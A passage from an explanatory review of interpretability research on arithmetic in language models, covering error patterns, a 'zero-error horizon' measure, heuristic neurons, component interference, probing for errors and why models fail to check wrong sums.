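| 7B | 668 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 84% |
| 14B | 287 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 87% |
| 32B | 140 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 86% |
| 72B | 141 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 90% |

Sato takes the falling correlation as a sign that larger models rely less on memorised answers and more on rules, but it falls partly because larger models make fewer errors. If a model gets a share q of the products wrong, the correlation can't exceed √(3q(1 − q)), and it reaches this limit only if every wrong product is rarer than every right one. A model that makes few errors must therefore have a low correlation, however it multiplies. As a share of its highest possible value, the correlation falls from 31% in the smallest model to 18% in the largest, a much gentler decline than the raw drop from 0.27 to 0.04.

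The wrong answers are better evidence. In the larger models, nearly 90% of errors differ from the correct product by a multiple of 10 up to 100, so the last digit is right and the answer is close. Confusing neighbouring multiplication facts would rarely produce such errors. For example, 34 × 29 is 986, and no other multiple of 34 or 29 differs from 986 by a multiple of 10 up to 100.

Sato also fitted a statistical model to the answers of all seven networks, comparing products that involve a carry with products that don't. A product involves a carry if some digit of one number times some digit of the other is at least 10. With each tenfold increase in network size, the odds of a right answer on products with a carry fell by a further 30% relative to the odds on products without one. Larger networks were still more accurate overall, but their remaining errors depended more on carries. Products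 without carries also have small digits, so they may be easier for other reasons.

These results are consistent with a model doing long multiplication and occasionally slipping. A model could also produce them by memorising the last digit of the product for each of the 100 pairs of final digits and combining it with a rough estimate of the product's size.

### The zero-error horizon

Accuracy depends on which problems the experimenter includes. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B look almost equally good on products up to 20 but not on products up to 99. Sato therefore proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model answers every instance correctly:

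horizon = max { n : T(n) ⊆ C }.

T(n) is the set of all instances up to size n, and C is the set of instances that the model answers correctly with a fixed prompt and greedy decoding. For multiplication, an instance's size is its larger factor.

A program can have high accuracy but a tiny horizon. For example, suppose a program always answers "no" when asked whether a string of brackets is balanced. It is 97% accurate on strings of up to ten brackets, because only 64 of the 2,046 are balanced. Its horizon is 1, because it fails on the two-bracket string "()".

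Sato measured the horizon of the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, without tools, on four tasks:

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Example beyond the horizon | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10414 | 10314 |
| Parity | Length of string | 4 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced brackets | Length of string | 10 | A string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
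| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | Five points joined by four lines | 2 | 3 |

In the last task, the model must find the fewest colours needed so that no two joined points share one. The bracket error is striking because no string of odd length can be balanced.

The multiplication horizon is based on 15,876 correct products, but the parity horizon covers only 30 strings. The parity horizon also does not measure the error rate on longer strings, since GPT-5.2 would have a horizon of 4 whether it failed on one of the 32 five-bit strings or on half of them.

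GPT-5.2 gave 10314 for 127 × 82, where the correct answer is 10414. Adding 127 × 80 = 10160 and 127 × 2 = 254 produces the same wrong answer if the carry from the tens column is dropped. The model can't have confused the problem with another product of two numbers up to 127, because 10314 is a multiple of the prime number 191. A single example can't establish which method the model used, but this one fits a slip in calculation better than a failure of recall.

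Written reasoning does not always prevent the bracket error. In January 2026, Sato used the web interface to ask GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, about a similar string, and the model often got the answer wrong.

Sato argues that a high horizon is evidence that a model uses rules, because memorised answers would leave gaps at random. Qwen2.5-72B got 1.4% of the 9,801 products wrong. If these errors had fallen at random, the model would have had about an even chance of a horizon of 7 or more, but its horizon was 42, so the errors are concentrated on larger numbers. But small products are probably more common in text, so a model that only recalled answers might show the same concentration.

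The measure is also unstable, since a single error can lower it drastically. The horizon of Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts. The GPT-5.2 figures therefore describe one version of the model under particular conditions, and later models have to be tested separately.

### Neurons that act as partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic by adding up the output of many partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by recalling whole answers or following a single method of calculation. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models, mainly on problems whose numbers and answers each fit in one token, such as 226 − 68.

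Researchers identified the components that affect the answer by replacing each one's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem and measuring how the answer probabilities changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on each operation.

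Each neuron activates on certain inputs and raises or lowers the scores of certain output tokens. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when both numbers are the same, or when the result has a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Neurons that respond to one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead of directly raising the scores of answers.

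An invented example shows how such rules combine. Suppose that three neurons each add one point to the numbers they favour when the problem is 226 − 68:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule determines the answer, but together they leave only 158. If the third neuron fails to respond, 158 ties with 168 and 178, so the likely errors are 10 or 20 too high. If the last-digit neuron fails, every number from 150 to 165 ties, and most errors will have a wrong last digit. In both cases, the wrong answers are consistent with the rules that still work. A last-digit neuron may depend on the periodic features described in the previous section.

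Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important neurons into such categories automatically and found a match for 91% of them. A neuron counted as a match if its most active inputs overlapped enough with the inputs a category predicts. The researchers chose the categories after looking at activity patterns and acknowledge that human preconceptions may have influenced the choice. Because there were many categories, some neurons would match by chance, so the 91% is weaker evidence than the experiments in which the researchers switched neurons off.

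In one experiment, researchers switched off all the neurons categorised under one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. Accuracy on the problems that fit stayed well above zero because other rules still supported the right answer. In another experiment, they chose which neurons to switch off for each problem, based only on its numbers and correct answer. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

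These experiments show that the neurons help to produce right answers. To explain wrong ones, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. On average, more rules applied to the failed problems than to the solved ones, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few might apply. But the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's score was slightly lower on the failed problems, so the researchers concluded that the rules apply but do not promote the right answer strongly enough.

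That comparison leaves out the support for other answers. The model writes whichever number has the highest score, so it can fail even when the correct answer gets strong support, if another number gets more. The gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer would be a better measure. It would also show whether the neurons that support the correct answer also support that wrong answer, as two of the three do for 168 in the invented example.

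### Sound components outvoted by faulty ones

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) examined this competition directly in *Failure by Interference*. Seven language models had to complete lines of code such as "print(str(str(str(123", which needs four closing brackets. Each model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the task is to choose one of four tokens. All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four. The four GPT-2 models never correctly completed a line that needed four.

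The researchers calculated which of the four tokens the output of each attention head and neuron favoured. Most of the accurate components were accurate for only one number of brackets, and many raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. But one attention head in CodeLlama-7b favoured the right token almost every time for all four numbers, while the full model averaged 96%.

Suppose a reliable head adds 3 points to the correct token and five unreliable ones each add 1 point to the same wrong token. The wrong token wins by 5 to 3. Doubling the reliable head's output makes the correct token win by 6 to 5. Rai and colleagues used this idea to improve the models, ranking the components by reliability on training examples and multiplying the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten attention heads strengthened, GPT-2 XL went from 0% to nearly 100% accuracy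 on lines that needed three or four brackets.

The result is less general than the percentages suggest. Within each task, the prompts differ only in the number inside the brackets, which doesn't affect the answer, so a head that is right on hundreds of prompts has distinguished only four cases. Rai and colleagues warn that the artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. Strengthening good components also does not prove that the others caused the errors. Weakening only the supposedly faulty ones would test that more directly.

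The same method brought smaller and less consistent gains on arithmetic. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication and from 25.4% to 31.7% on addition. Llama3-8B improved from 74.1% to 80.1% on multiplication but only from 82.3% to 84.3% on addition, and GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. Interference may well cause some arithmetic errors, but strengthening reliable heads corrected only a minority of the errors.

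### The same problem in symbols, words and code

If a model lacked the rules for a product, it should fail however the question is worded. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as plain symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The table shows their accuracy on 2,520 products with answers below 1,000:

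| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model solved more than three times as many multiplication problems in code as in symbols. Many of its errors on symbols therefore can't come from missing arithmetic knowledge. A pattern of errors measured in one format also may not hold in another.

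Naganna and colleagues located the most important late-layer neurons separately for each format and found a small group common to all three. Switching off this group severely damaged the answers in every format, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The neurons' roles were similar but not identical across formats, and on average only 31% fell into exactly the same set of rule categories in all three.

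Naganna and colleagues then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in another format but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from different activity in shared neurons, not from separate mechanisms for each format.

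The shared neurons produce the answer, so their activity in a successful run already contains the right answer, and the transfer may work simply because it copies that answer into the failed run. The comparison with random neurons cannot rule this out, because random neurons would not contain the answer. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can output the right number when these neurons supply it, but not why they failed to supply it. One cause could be a difference in how the earlier layers read the two formats.

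### Right answers inside wrong runs

A stronger claim is that the model's internal activity contains the right answer even when its output is wrong. Wen and colleagues' probes on Qwen3-4B gave some support for this, and Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) report similar results for Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They used 800 sums, 400 of which the model had got wrong, each adding two three-digit numbers. They trained probes on the model's activity just before it wrote the first digit of its answer.

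In the last layers, the best probes recovered the model's output digit with about 92% accuracy. Probes trained on the correct digit were also over 90% accurate. The model got half the sums wrong, so a probe with 90% accuracy recovers the correct digit in at least 80% of those sums, even if all its errors fall among them.

Such a probe might be doing the addition itself. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, where the digits of the two numbers were already readable with 88 to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should have found the answer there too, but the probes succeeded only in the deeper layers. The researchers think the probes are more likely to be refining partial and noisy information that the model fails to use fully than reading a clean copy of the correct answer.

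Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's first digit would be right. But in the models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, errors in the first digit were concentrated on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, so a probe that recognised such sums could predict many errors without any information about the correct digit. A classifier given only the two numbers would be a useful baseline.

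The accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 sums wrong and a detector is right 90% of the time on both wrong and correct answers, the detector will flag 45 of the errors but also 95 correct answers. Only about a third of its warnings will be justified.

Sun and colleagues tried the detector on written solutions to word problems that required only addition. Without retraining, it judged about 85% of the steps correctly. They prompted the model to redo each flagged calculation, telling it that the step looked suspicious. The best prompts corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps that the detector caught, and all 22 correct steps that it flagged by mistake stayed correct.

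The low correction rate weakens the claim that the model "knows" the answer. If the model had the right number and had merely failed to write it, a second attempt should have succeeded more often. A probe has an advantage over the model because researchers train it on correct answers to find whatever combination of the model's activations best predicts them.

### Computing without checking

Sometimes a model can compute the right answer but does not use it to check a wrong one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models worked solutions to word problems and asked them to judge whether each was valid. In one example, the correct sum is 5 + 8 = 13, and the solution ends by stating how many apples Jane has.

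The models detected errors fairly well when the equation and the final answer disagreed, as when a solution claimed that 5 + 8 = 16 but gave Jane 13 apples. Accuracy ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its mathematical version. All the models had great difficulty when the same wrong number appeared in both places, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was only 12%. Yet every model got all of these sums right when it had to complete the equation itself.

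Attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, explain much of this pattern. They compare the digits of the calculated result with those of the final answer. If both numbers are 16, the heads respond as they do to a correct solution. Replacing the activity of six such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B with their activity on a solution that contradicted itself was enough to control whether the model reported an error.

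The models do compute the correct result, 13, but a probe could read it only from the higher layers, after the middle layers had made the comparison. To test whether this order was the problem, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the internal state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at the first digit of the result, where the network has already worked out the next digit. They added this state to layer 1 at the position of the second digit, which made the correct digit available early, alongside the wrong one. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on errors that the model could already detect.

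This is stronger evidence that a model has the right answer than probes alone provide, because the model writes that answer when asked and detects the error once the information arrives early enough. But these were sums of two single digits with two-digit results (10 to 18), which the models had mastered completely. When a model gets a long sum wrong, its later layers may not contain a correct result to compare with.
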